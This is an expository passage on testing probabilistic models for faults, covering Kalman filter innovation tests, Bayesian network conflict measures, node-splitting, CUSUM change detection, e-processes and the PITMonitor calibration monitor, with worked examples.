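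Duffie and colleagues cite subprime mortgages as a case in which lenders left out a risk factor shared by many loans. Most models of mortgage losses didn't allow for the possibility that borrowers' finances were worse than their documents stated. If brokers were generally careless about documents, this error would affect many loans at once, so spreading money over more loans would give little protection. Financial institutions had reported losses of about $800 billion by the time the paper appeared.

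A hidden factor can represent a cause that nobody has identified, but its size is still estimated from past data. Even with 25 years of records, Duffie and colleagues found it hard to estimate how quickly the factor returns to its average. Accounting for that uncertainty further raised the estimated probability of large losses.

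## Which checks compare the model with each new observation?

For hours, Hitomi's software received star tracker readings that didn't match the filter's predictions, though it never had the satellite's true direction to compare with its estimate. Kalman filters, hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks all assign probabilities to possible observations before they arrive, so engineers can check those predictions against the actual observations without knowing the hidden state. Engineers can't use the posterior for this check, because it only gives the probabilities of the model's hypotheses relative to each other.

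### How large are the innovations?

A Kalman filter predicts how large its innovations should be. For a single measured quantity, their variance is $S_k=P^-_k+R$, the uncertainty of the prediction plus the measurement noise. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) divides the squared innovation by this variance:

$$\epsilon_k=\frac{(z_k-\hat{x}^-_k)^2}{S_k}$$

If the filter's model is right, the NIS follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. It then averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of steps. In the water tank example, the filter predicted 20 °C and $S$ was 8. A reading of 22 °C gives an NIS of 0.5, and a reading of 80 °C gives 450.

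For a sensor that measures several quantities at once, the expected NIS equals the number of quantities. Pavlasek, Walsh and Forbes (2021) divide the NIS by that number in *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation*, so that the expected value is always 1. They note that a higher average can mean that the filter's variance is too small or that its estimates are biased.

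Most faults are harder to spot than a reading of 80 °C. In the earlier filter that assumed a hundredth of the true process noise, the NIS exceeds 3.84 in 42% of steps, so most single readings still look normal. Averaging the NIS over a window of $N$ steps makes the fault much easier to detect. If the model is right, the sum over the window follows a chi-squared distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom. For 20 steps, the sum lies between 9.59 and 34.17 in 95% of windows, so the average lies between 0.48 and 1.71.

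The mismatched filter's innovations have a variance of 6.57 instead of the expected 1.105, so its long-run average NIS is 5.9, far outside these bounds. The average should include readings that a gate has rejected, since those have the largest innovations.

### Do the innovations repeat themselves?

Innovations should also be uncorrelated over time. If one innovation helped to predict the next, the filter could have used that information to make a better prediction. To test this, engineers calculate the correlation between neighbouring innovations:

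$$\hat{r}=\frac{\sum_k \nu_k\,\nu_{k+1}}{\sum_k \nu_k^2},\qquad \nu_k=z_k-\hat{x}^-_k$$

If the model is correct, $\hat{r}$ over $N$ steps lies within about $\pm1.96/\sqrt{N}$ of zero 95% of the time, or within $\pm0.2$ for 100 steps. The table gives the long-run results of both tests for the filter with $Q=0.01$ and $R=1$ under the changes considered earlier.

| What is true after the change | Average NIS | Correlation of neighbouring innovations | Coverage of 95% intervals |
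|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Process noise rises from 0.01 to 1 | 5.9 | 0.75 | 22% |
| Measurement noise rises from 1 to 100 | 95 | −0.05 | 21% |
| Each measurement error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one | 0.56 | 0.82 | 59% |
| Process noise falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 99% |

When the measurement errors are correlated, the filter is overconfident even though its NIS is low. Successive readings have similar errors, so the estimate follows those errors and the next reading falls close to it. The NIS is low because it measures how well the filter predicts the sensor's readings, including their errors, rather than how well it estimates the temperature. Someone who took the low NIS as a sign of excessive caution might reduce the assumed noise and make the overconfidence worse. The correlation test detects the correlated errors.

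A stuck sensor also produces a low NIS. If the tank's thermometer sticks at 22 °C when the filter predicts 20 °C, the estimate moves to 22 °C within a few steps and the innovations shrink toward zero. The average NIS over the first 20 steps is about 0.05, well below the lower bound of 0.48. An alarm that reacts only to high NIS values would miss this fault, however far the true temperature drifted from the estimate.

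A filter's average NIS can match its expected value even when the filter's noise settings are wrong. In their 2023 paper on tuning, Chen and colleagues simulate an object moving in two dimensions and compare a correct filter with one that assumes too little noise in one direction and too much in the other. For example, the incorrect filter assumes measurement noise of 0.122 instead of 0.2 in the first direction and 0.294 instead of 0.1 in the second. Both filters have an average NIS of 2, the expected value for two measurements, because the incorrect filter's overconfidence in one direction offsets its underconfidence in the other.

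The variance of the NIS can reveal such a fault. Suppose the two directions contribute averages of 1.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 each. The NIS still averages 2, but its variance is $2(1.7^2+0.3^2)$, or about 6, instead of 4. Chen and colleagues therefore propose checking the variance of the NIS as well as its mean. They also compare predictions over several lengths of time, because settings that look right for predictions a tenth of a second ahead can fail for longer ones. Testing each direction separately would be a simpler way to catch the fault in this example.

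### Testing the state error in simulation

A more direct test replaces the innovation with the error in the estimate itself. Engineers call the result the normalised estimation error squared (NEES):

$$\frac{(x_k-\hat{x}_k)^2}{P_k}$$

The NEES should also average 1 for a single quantity. In the example where the filter assumes too little process noise, it averages 48, compared with 5.9 for the NIS. The NIS is less sensitive because each innovation also contains measurement noise, which the filter has estimated correctly. With correlated measurement errors, the NEES averages 5.6, correctly indicating that the filter is overconfident, while the NIS of 0.56 wrongly suggests that it is underconfident.

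The NEES requires the true state $x_k$, so computing it usually means running a simulation. Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to simulate the system many times with fresh noise, run the filter on each set of measurements and average the NEES across the runs at each time step. The same chi-squared bounds apply, with the number of runs in place of the number of steps. The NIS test can also be used on a live system, by averaging over time instead of across runs.

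A filter that passes the NEES test has the correct variance for the simulated world. If the engineers give the simulation the same process noise of 0.01 that they gave the filter, the filter will pass whatever the real noise is. The test is good at finding errors caused by approximations, such as the false information about heading in the robot example, because the simulation can include the exact geometry that the filter leaves out.

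### How probable was the latest observation?

A hidden Markov model calculates the probability of each new observation as part of its normal work:

$$p(o_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})=\sum_j\Big[\sum_i P(i\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})\,a_{ij}\Big]\,b_j(o_t)$$

The inner sum is the model's forecast of the hidden state, and the outer sum turns it into a forecast of the observation. For the ice cream diary with entries of three, one and three, the model gave probabilities of 34%, 32% and 26%. These need no extra calculation, because each is the sum of the $\alpha$ values on that day divided by the sum on the day before.

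A low probability isn't necessarily surprising. If a thousand outcomes are equally likely, every one of them has a probability of 0.1%. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, deal with this by comparing each score with the score the model expected. They designed the method for Bayesian networks, but it works for any series of predictions. If the model gives outcome $y$ a probability of $p_t(y)$ at step $t$, and $y_t$ is what happens, the score, its expected value and its variance are

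$$s_t=-\log p_t(y_t),\qquad E_t=-\sum_y p_t(y)\log p_t(y),\qquad V_t=\sum_y p_t(y)\log^2 p_t(y)-E_t^2$$

and the test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{\sum_t s_t-\sum_t E_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}}$$

If the predictions are right, $Z$ approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 after enough steps. A high value means that improbable outcomes occurred more often than predicted, and a low value means that they occurred less often.

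Suppose Eisner's diary contains a two for every day of June, perhaps because he filled it in from memory at the end of the month. Two ice creams have a probability of 0.4 on both hot and cold days, so the entries contain no information about the weather, and the probability of a hot day settles at 56%. Nothing in that posterior looks wrong, but each entry scores 0.92, below the average of 1.09 expected under the model, and after 30 days $Z$ is about −5.7.

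For continuous readings, the probability integral transform gives a more detailed picture. It replaces each reading with the probability that the model had given to a reading that low or lower:

$$u_t=P(o\le o_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})$$

If the predictions are right, a tenth of the readings should fall in the lowest tenth of the predicted distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. The values of $u_t$ should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they should also be independent of each other. For counts, such as the number of ice creams, $u_t$ would jump between a few values, so statisticians pick a random point within each jump to restore the even spread.

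The shape of the distribution shows the kind of fault. Overconfident predictions put too many values near 0 and 1, underconfident ones put too many in the middle, and biased ones put too many at one end. In the Kalman filter with too little process noise, the lowest and highest tenths of the range from 0 to 1 each contain 30% of the values instead of 10%, and the middle two tenths together contain 8% instead of 20%.

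This transform detects both faults of the vibration sensor discussed earlier. A reading of 10, which gave the worn state a posterior of 99.99%, has a $u$ within one part in $10^{18}$ of 1. The sensor stuck at 0 is harder to detect because each reading has a high likelihood and an ordinary $u$ of about 0.49. But 20 values in a row would fall in the same tenth of the range from 0 to 1 by chance about once in $10^{19}$ attempts.

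The model must predict each observation before using it. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* that values of this kind may not be evenly spread if the same data are used to fit and test the model. The model has already adapted to the observations, so the test tends to miss real faults. Predicting each observation from earlier ones avoids this, as long as the transition and emission tables also come from earlier data.

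### Do the findings fit together?

A Bayesian network often receives all its evidence about a case at once, with no sequence of predictions to check. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a measure of whether the findings in a single case fit together. For findings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

$$\text{conf}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\log_2\frac{P(x_1)\times\cdots\times P(x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

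The numerator is the probability that the findings would have together if they were independent, and the denominator is the probability that the network gives the combination. Correct findings usually support each other because they have common causes. Their joint probability is then higher than the numerator, so the measure is negative. A positive value is a sign of conflict, and each bit corresponds to a factor of two in the ratio.

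In their example, Mr Holmes has a burglar alarm and a seismometer at home. Earthquakes and burglars can both set off the alarm, and both usually cause vibrations. One day the alarm rings but the seismometer shows no movement. *Analyses in Bayesian Networks* (Kjærulff, 2005) works through a version in which the network gives a burglary a probability of 38%, which doesn't reveal any problem. But the network gives a still seismometer a probability of 0.44, a ringing alarm 0.55, and the two together only 0.012. The conflict is $\log_2(0.44\times0.55/0.012)$, or 4.3 bits, so the combination is about 20 times rarer than if the two findings were unrelated.

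The cause could be a broken seismometer or something the network doesn't contain. It could also be a rare event that the network does contain. Jensen and colleagues add a flood to the network, which can set off the alarm without any vibration and has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. Adding a hypothesis $H$ to the findings changes the measure by $\log_2[P(H)/P(H\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)]$, so $H$ can explain the conflict away if

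$$\log_2\frac{P(H\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(H)}>\text{conf}(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

With their numbers, the conflict is 4.5 bits and the left-hand side of the rule is 5.6 for a flood. The evidence makes a flood nearly 50 times as probable, but still only about 5% likely. Holmes therefore has a possible explanation to check. When he looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, the probability of a flood rises to 84%.

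This works only for explanations already in the network. The builders of MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disease, tried to cover the rest by adding a state called "other" to some variables. Jensen and colleagues describe how hard it was to assign probabilities to the findings under "other" without knowing what it stood for. The builders fed the network conflicting data and adjusted the probability tables until "other" became probable at the right times. The extra states also risked making the calculations much larger.

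### Tests on a medical network and a power plant

Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on the part of MUNIN for a thumb muscle. Steen Andreassen, who had built the model, supplied a complete set of findings for a healthy patient. To their surprise, the conflict was 23.3 bits, which means that the network gave this combination a probability 10 million times lower than if the findings had been unrelated. They split the measure into the conflict between groups of findings and the conflict within each group, and traced the problem to one small part of the network. Andreassen then realised that he had given an amplitude as 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the right value, the measure fell to −1.5.

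Typical findings for a patient with a muscle disease gave large negative values, as they should. When Jensen and colleagues entered a diagnosis of that disease with a healthy patient's findings, the diagnosis conflicted with the full set of findings but not with a couple of normal results alone. These results are encouraging, but they come from only a few cases and don't establish how often the measure raises false alarms. Jensen and colleagues wrote that the meaning of particular positive values needed more work.

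Nielsen and Jensen (2005), in *Alert Systems for production Plants*, applied the conflict measure to a coal-fired power station. Faults there were too rare to learn from, and the engineers couldn't specify how each one would appear in the sensor readings. So Nielsen and Jensen trained a network only on normal operation, using 9,600 sets of 87 simultaneous readings, and calculated the conflict for each new set.

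Researchers analysed two records of real faults before the engineers told them what had happened. In the first, the conflict measure became positive at observation 1,136 and stayed positive. The engineers then said that a pipe carrying coal had become clogged between observations 1,100 and 1,144. To find the source, the method repeatedly dropped the reading whose removal reduced the conflict most. This identified the coal's water-content sensor, because the pipe had no sensor and a wrong value for water content would have explained the plant's energy balance.

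In the second record, the measure indicated a fault from the first observation, and the engineers confirmed that a temperature sensor had already failed. The method traced the conflict to six signals. Four were relevant, and the other two were target values set by operators rather than measurements.

A third record came from a period of unusually wet coal, which wasn't a fault but could have led to one. The measure averaged −7.4, compared with −20.0 in normal operation, but it stayed below zero almost throughout, so a threshold at zero would not have detected this change.

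The zero threshold can also miss serious faults. Nielsen and Jensen tested simulated leaks and other faults in an oil production facility with 140 sensors, and the measure stayed negative during all of them. When most sensors agree strongly, their negative contribution outweighs the positive contribution from the few that conflict. For example, if the healthy sensors contribute −40 and a fault adds 20, the total is still −20. Large faults caused visible jumps in the measure, but small ones were much harder to see. Nielsen and Jensen recommend watching for jumps as well as positive values, but they left the design of an automatic test for later.

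The measure can also miss a problem when findings are individually rare. The earlier network that contained only flu and colds gave a measles patient's fever, rash and white spots a joint probability of 1 in 200,000. The separate probabilities are 0.5, 0.01 and 0.001, and their product is also 1 in 200,000, so the conflict is exactly zero. The two figures match because the rash and spots are independent of everything else in the network, so their rarity lowers both figures equally.

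An older measure, the surprise index, would detect this case. It adds up the probabilities of all combinations that are no more probable than the observed one, which gives 1 in 100,000 for the measles patient. The suggested threshold for raising an alarm is between 1% and 10%. But Jensen and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of findings, so the index is impractical for large networks. Checking the joint probability as well as the conflict is sensible.

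### When faulty sensors agree

A shared fault can make evidence look more consistent than usual. In the earlier example, two valve sensors each report "open" half the time and disagree in 9.5% of cases. The probability that the first reports "open" and the second reports "closed" is therefore 4.75%, which gives a conflict of $\log_2(0.25/0.0475)$, or 2.4 bits. The probability that both report "open" is 45.25%, which gives a conflict of −0.86 bits.

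After the technician connects both sensors to one power supply, the sensors always agree. Every case now scores −0.86, including the 5% in which both sensors are wrong, so the check raises fewer alarms than before.

A single case can't reveal this fault, because healthy sensors usually agree too. But healthy sensors should agree in only 90.5% of cases, so the probability of $n$ agreements in a row is $0.905^n$, which falls below 5% at $n=31$. After 31 cases without a disagreement, an engineer has reason to suspect a shared fault, even without knowing whether the valve was open.

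### Splitting a network at one node

When a network combines many sources, averaging can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose one group of instruments measures a temperature of 20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.3, and another measures 21.5 °C with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the network treats the two measurements as independent, Bayes' theorem gives a combined estimate of 20.5 °C with a standard deviation of 0.24. This estimate is more certain than either measurement, even though the two disagree.

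Presanis and colleagues describe a general way to find such disagreements, called node-splitting. It makes two copies of the variable in question, gives each copy half of the evidence and compares the two posteriors. If $\delta$ is the difference between the copies, the conflict p-value for a continuous variable with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution is

$$c=2\min\{P(\delta>0),\,P(\delta<0)\}$$

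A value of $c$ near zero means the two groups of evidence are unlikely to describe the same quantity. The temperature estimates differ by 1.5 °C, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 °C, so $c$ is 0.003.

One application of the method is to a model of HIV among pregnant women that combines 12 sources of data. A rough calculation from those sources shows the kind of conflict the method is meant to find. Among the women not born in sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5% injected drugs. Since 2.1% of women who injected drugs had HIV, about 0.032% of the group both injected drugs and had HIV. In total, 0.054% of the group had HIV, so women who injected drugs accounted for about 59% of the infections.

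The model assumes that all infected drug users had serotype B of the virus, so at least 59% of the infected women in this group should have had it. A direct survey found it in only 5 of 31. Chance may explain part of the gap, since the estimates for drug users depend on surveys that found only 12 and 10 relevant women. Still, unlike a single posterior for the whole model, the comparison shows which sources and assumptions to examine.

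For a variable with a few possible values, the method instead calculates the probability that the two copies agree. Presanis and colleagues give the example of a disease test that is right for 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people. When they compare the disease's prior probability $\pi$ with the evidence from a positive result, the probability of agreement is $0.1+0.8\pi$, or 10.8% for a disease that affects 1 person in 100. The test is also positive 10.8% of the time, so a correct model would produce this much apparent conflict in about a tenth of patients.

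Checking many nodes produces some false alarms by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) adjusts the results for the number of tests. Node-splitting also locates a conflict without describing it well. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) points out that the method doesn't use statistics that could better characterise the conflict.

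### Monitoring a network over many cases

Spiegelhalter and colleagues add up their prediction scores over a series of cases to find faults that no single case reveals. They tested several such monitors on CHILD, a network for diagnosing heart and lung conditions that make newborns look blue. An expert had supplied the network's probabilities, and Great Ormond Street Hospital in London provided 168 real cases.

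A parent-child monitor tests one row of a probability table. For babies who had been short of oxygen at birth, the network initially gave the condition PFC a probability of about 20%. The first such baby had PFC, which produced a score of 1.63. The expected score was 1.61, so $Z$ was close to zero. The second baby had a condition with a probability of about 4% under the network, and $Z$ rose to 2.25. By the end, 19 of the 31 babies in this group had PFC, while the expert's figures implied about 6.

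The result depends on whether the network learns. When Spiegelhalter and colleagues kept the expert's probabilities fixed, $Z$ continued to rise. When they let each case update those probabilities, the predictions improved and $Z$ settled near zero. The fixed version tests the original probabilities and the learning version tests whether the network has adapted, so it is useful to run both.

A parent-child monitor needs the parent's true value, which is hidden for many variables. A node monitor tests predictions of an observed variable instead. The unconditional version tests the prediction made before the case arrives, and the conditional version tests the prediction made using all the other findings in the case. For the disease variable with fixed probabilities, the unconditional $Z$ was 5.9 and the conditional $Z$ was 1.4. The expert had misjudged how common the diseases were, but the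 network predicted them reasonably well from a baby's symptoms.

Several of the other values were strongly negative, such as the conditional $Z$ of −5.1 for the carbon dioxide report. Spiegelhalter and colleagues interpret these values as caution, because the outcomes with the highest predicted probabilities happened even more often than predicted. Expert probabilities for congenital heart disease had shown the opposite tendency in earlier tests. Spiegelhalter et al., in *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, checked nearly 1,000 probabilities from three cardiologists against data on 200 babies and found them generally reliable but somewhat too extreme.

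A negative $Z$ can also indicate a shared fault. For the two valve sensors, a parent-child monitor would miss the fault because each sensor is still right 95% of the time, and an unconditional node monitor would miss it because each still reports "open" half the time. A conditional monitor predicts the second sensor's report from the first, and after the fault this prediction succeeds every time instead of 90.5% of the time. Its $Z$ falls below −1.96 after 37 cases. This is slightly slower than counting agreements, but nobody has to suspect these two sensors in advance.

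*Sequential model criticism in probabilistic expert systems* (Cowell, Dawid and Spiegelhalter, 1993) studies how such monitors behave on simulated data. *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs* later extends them to models that represent a process as a tree of possible events, with examples on children's hospital admissions and radicalisation in prisons.

### Checking another system's outputs

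*Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) proposes using a Bayesian network to monitor an AI system whose internal workings are unknown. One example is a medical system that recommends treatments in many hospitals. Experts at one hospital would build a network that represents that hospital's protocols, and the monitor would compare each recommendation with the network.

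The ordinary conflict measure would also react to unusual combinations of symptoms, which aren't the AI system's fault. Onnes and colleagues therefore subtract the conflict among the inputs $i$, which leaves only the conflict between the inputs and the output $o$:

$$\log\frac{P(o)\,P(i)}{P(o,i)}=\log\frac{P(o)}{P(o\mid i)}$$

All these probabilities come from the experts' network, given the system's working context. If the network recommends a treatment for 40% of patients in general but only 5% of those with this patient's symptoms, the measure is 3 bits.

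A positive score means only that the inputs made the output less probable, and Onnes and colleagues say that this may not be enough reason to raise an alarm. A treatment whose probability falls from 90% to 80% gets a positive score although it is still the usual choice, while one whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.5% gets a negative score although the protocol almost never recommends it. A monitor would probably also need a threshold on $P(o\mid i)$ itself. Onnes and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the method in practice, which would first require a tested network of a hospital's norms.

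## How late do the alarms come, and what do they miss?

The checks in the last section can detect many faults eventually, but a warning is useful only if it comes before the damage. For example, suppose a Kalman filter assumes that the quantity it tracks is constant, with no process noise. After averaging 100 measurements, each with an error variance of 1, it calculates a standard deviation of 0.1 for its estimate. The quantity then starts to rise by 0.1 per step. The table compares the filter's lag at a given step with the chance that a 5% test on that step's innovation raises an alarm.

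| Steps after the rise begins | Lag behind the true value | Lag ÷ calculated standard deviation | Chance of an alarm at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 1.83 | 20 | 45% |
| 30 | 2.64 | 30 | 76% |

After five steps, the filter's 95% interval contains the true value only about once in 800 cases. Yet the test raises an alarm in just 8% of cases, compared with 5% when nothing is wrong.

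The test is slow because the measurement noise in each innovation has a standard deviation of 1, ten times what the filter calculates for its estimate. An error can therefore be many of the filter's calculated standard deviations and still be small compared with the sensor noise. A longer stable record makes the mismatch worse. If the filter had averaged 10,000 measurements before the rise, after five steps its estimate would be off by 50 calculated standard deviations, and the chance of an alarm would still be 8%.

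### Adding up small surprises

A test on one innovation doesn't use the earlier ones. Averaging the last ten innovations raises the chance of an alarm at step 10 from 16% to 39%, and at step 20 from 45% to 99.5%. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a Kalman filter's average innovation over a sliding window is close to zero. The window length is hard to choose, because a short window misses small shifts and a long one dilutes a recent shift with innovations from before it began.

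The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this choice. Let $z_t$ be the innovation divided by its predicted standard deviation. The test keeps a running total

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-d)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The allowance $d$ makes the total fall on average while the model is right. If the innovations shift upward by more than $d$, the total rises on average. Resetting negative totals to zero matters because otherwise a long good record would build up a large negative total, which a fault would first have to cancel. A second total with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$ detects downward shifts. *From Static to Dynamic Tag Population Estimation* (2015) uses such a pair of totals with an extended Kalman filter that estimates a changing number of electronic tags.

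JMP, which makes statistics software, gives the average number of readings before an alarm for a CUSUM with $d=0.5$ and $h=5$, and for a test that raises an alarm at any single reading more than three standard deviations from the expected value.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-reading test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
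| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the single-reading test and still detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast. In the drift example, it raises an alarm by step 20 in at least 93% of cases, compared with 54% for the single-reading test. But the alarm still comes late. Without random noise, the CUSUM's total would reach the alarm threshold of 5 at step 16, when the estimate is already off by 16 of the standard deviations calculated by the filter.

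According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), the CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay of all tests with the same average time between false alarms, provided the designer knows in advance how the data will be distributed after the change. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $d$ to half the shift one wants to detect, and notes that a small $d$ works well for small shifts but makes the test slow to detect large ones.

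Raising the threshold $h$ reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the data shift at reading 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the shift 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but it gave a false alarm at reading 112.

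They also give a lower limit on the average delay of any test. When false alarms are rare, it is approximately

$$\text{delay}\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(\text{average readings between false alarms})}{D}$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy between the data after the change and the data before it. For a bell curve whose mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D=\delta^2/2$, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about $2.3/D$ readings. That is 5 readings for a shift of one standard deviation, but 460 for a shift of a tenth of one.

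### False alarms from a sound model

A filter that runs a 5% test ten times a second makes 36,000 tests an hour and gives 1,800 false alarms, even if its model is perfect. Operators would soon ignore them. Reducing the false alarms to one an hour requires raising the threshold for a single innovation from 1.96 to 4.2 standard deviations, which lowers the chance of an alarm at step 20 of the drift example from 45% to less than 1%.

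Slower monitoring also produces false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that someone who checks a model's calibration every day at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. If the daily tests are independent, a year of them will produce about 18 false alarms on average, and the chance of having none is less than one in 100 million.

Raising a CUSUM's threshold can make false alarms much rarer while adding only a few seconds of delay. With the settings in the table and ten readings a second, a sound filter gives a false alarm every 46 seconds on average. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that a single running total with threshold $h$ averages at least $e^h$ readings between false alarms, so false alarms become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises. With two totals, a threshold of about 20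 is enough to reduce them to one a year. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation then rises from 10 readings to about 41, or from one second to about four.

This calculation assumes that the innovations of a healthy filter are independent and follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of real filters. If a slightly wrong model makes successive innovations correlated, they can build up in the running total as they would after a fault. An engineer who wants one false alarm a year should therefore check the rate on a long record of normal operation.

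*Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) explains that a CUSUM is almost certain to raise a false alarm eventually, however high its threshold, so designers limit the rate of false alarms rather than the probability of ever having one.

A test can also have a long average time to a false alarm and still give many early ones, as Ramdas (2026) notes in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*. For example, a test that raises a false alarm at the first reading half the time, and at the 2,000th reading otherwise, has an average of about 1,000 readings.

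Ramdas studies tests called e-detectors, which rule this out. With a threshold of $b$, the chance of a false alarm in the first $t$ readings is at most $t/b$. If $b=1{,}000$, for example, the chance is at most 1% in the first ten readings. If someone uses the data to decide when to stop watching, the same limit holds with the expected number of readings in place of $t$. Ramdas also proved that every test with this stronger guarantee is equivalent to some e-detector.

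### Scores that stay valid however long one watches

An e-process limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It is a running score that works like a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the model at every step, and the bets are set up so that nobody can expect to make money if the model is right. In the simplest kind, the score after $t$ steps is a product,

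$$M_t=E_1\times E_2\times\cdots\times E_t$$

where each factor $E_t$ is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1, given everything that came before, if the model is right. Ville's inequality then gives

$$P(M_t\text{ ever reaches }1/\alpha)\le\alpha$$

An alarm set at a score of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitor runs. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary p-value, which is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. With an e-process, an analyst can check the score as often as they like and use what they see to decide whether to stop.

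For a Kalman filter, one possible factor is $E_t=e^{z_t-1/2}$, which is a bet that the innovations have shifted upward by one standard deviation. If they have, the logarithm of the score rises by 0.5 per reading on average, so it reaches $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, after about 6 readings. But while the filter is sound, the logarithm falls by 0.5 per reading on average. After 1,000 sound readings, the score is typically around $e^{-500}$, and a shift of that size would take about 1,000 more readings to bring it back to 1.

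A CUSUM solves this by resetting its total to zero, but then a false alarm is eventually certain. An e-process solves it by dividing the initial capital among many gamblers who start betting at different times. Farran gives the gambler who starts at reading $\tau$ a share of $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$. These shares add up to 1 over all future readings, so the 5% guarantee still holds.

Gamblers who start later have less capital, so they take longer to raise an alarm. The gambler who starts at reading 1,000 has about a millionth of a unit and must multiply it by 20 million. In the example above, that takes about 34 readings instead of 6. For a fault at reading 1,000,000, it takes about 61. The delay grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the starting time.

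### PITMonitor

Farran's PITMonitor applies this idea to calibration. For each outcome, it computes the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model gave to a result that low or lower. In a stable process, each new PIT value is equally likely to take any rank among all the values so far. PITMonitor therefore converts each new value into its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and bets that the ranks won't be evenly spread.

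PITMonitor divides the range of ranks into 100 bins and counts how often past ranks have fallen into each. It multiplies the score by 3 if 3% of past ranks fell into the new rank's bin, and halves it if 0.5% did. Each bin's multiplier is set using only earlier ranks, so the expected multiplier is 1 when the ranks are evenly spread. PITMonitor doesn't assume a shape for the distribution or need an initial period of clean data.

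Because PITMonitor uses ranks, it detects changes in calibration but not bad calibration itself. If a model has been overconfident to the same degree since its first day, the ranks are evenly spread and the chance of an alarm never exceeds 5%. A model that becomes better calibrated can also trigger an alarm.

Farran tested it on artificial data with an initially well-calibrated neural network that predicts a number and a standard deviation. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 readings before the change and 2,500 after it. The change was abrupt, gradual or local. Local changes affected only part of the input range at first and spread in three stages. The table gives the average delay, measured in readings, for only the streams in which the monitor detected the change without an earlier false alarm.

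| Monitor | False alarms before the change | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Local change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

PITMonitor detected the change in every stream where it hadn't already given a false alarm, but it took 25 times as long to detect a local change as an abrupt one. A local change leaves most predictions correct, so the evidence builds up slowly. Meanwhile, the affected inputs keep getting wrong probabilities. When a change came in stages, PITMonitor's estimate of when it began was usually closest to the last and strongest stage. This happened in 9,629 of 10,000 runs in a further test.

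ADWIN, an older method that adjusts the length of its window to the data, was faster in all three conditions and gave fewer false alarms. But its guarantee applies to only one window at a time, so false alarms can accumulate over a long stream. The experiment's sound period of 2,500 readings is too short to show how much this matters. Farran also ran the older methods with their default settings, so Page–Hinkley's very high false alarm rate, for example, probably reflects poor settings more than a poor method. The experiment confirms that PITMonitor's guarantee holds in practice but doesn't yet show that PITMonitor is the better choice.

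PITMonitor can also miss a change that follows a long stable period. Readings taken after the change join the record that determines the ranks, so as they accumulate, new ranks start to look evenly spread again. The histogram also adapts more slowly if it contains many old counts. If the score doesn't reach 20 before the signal fades, PITMonitor may never raise an alarm.

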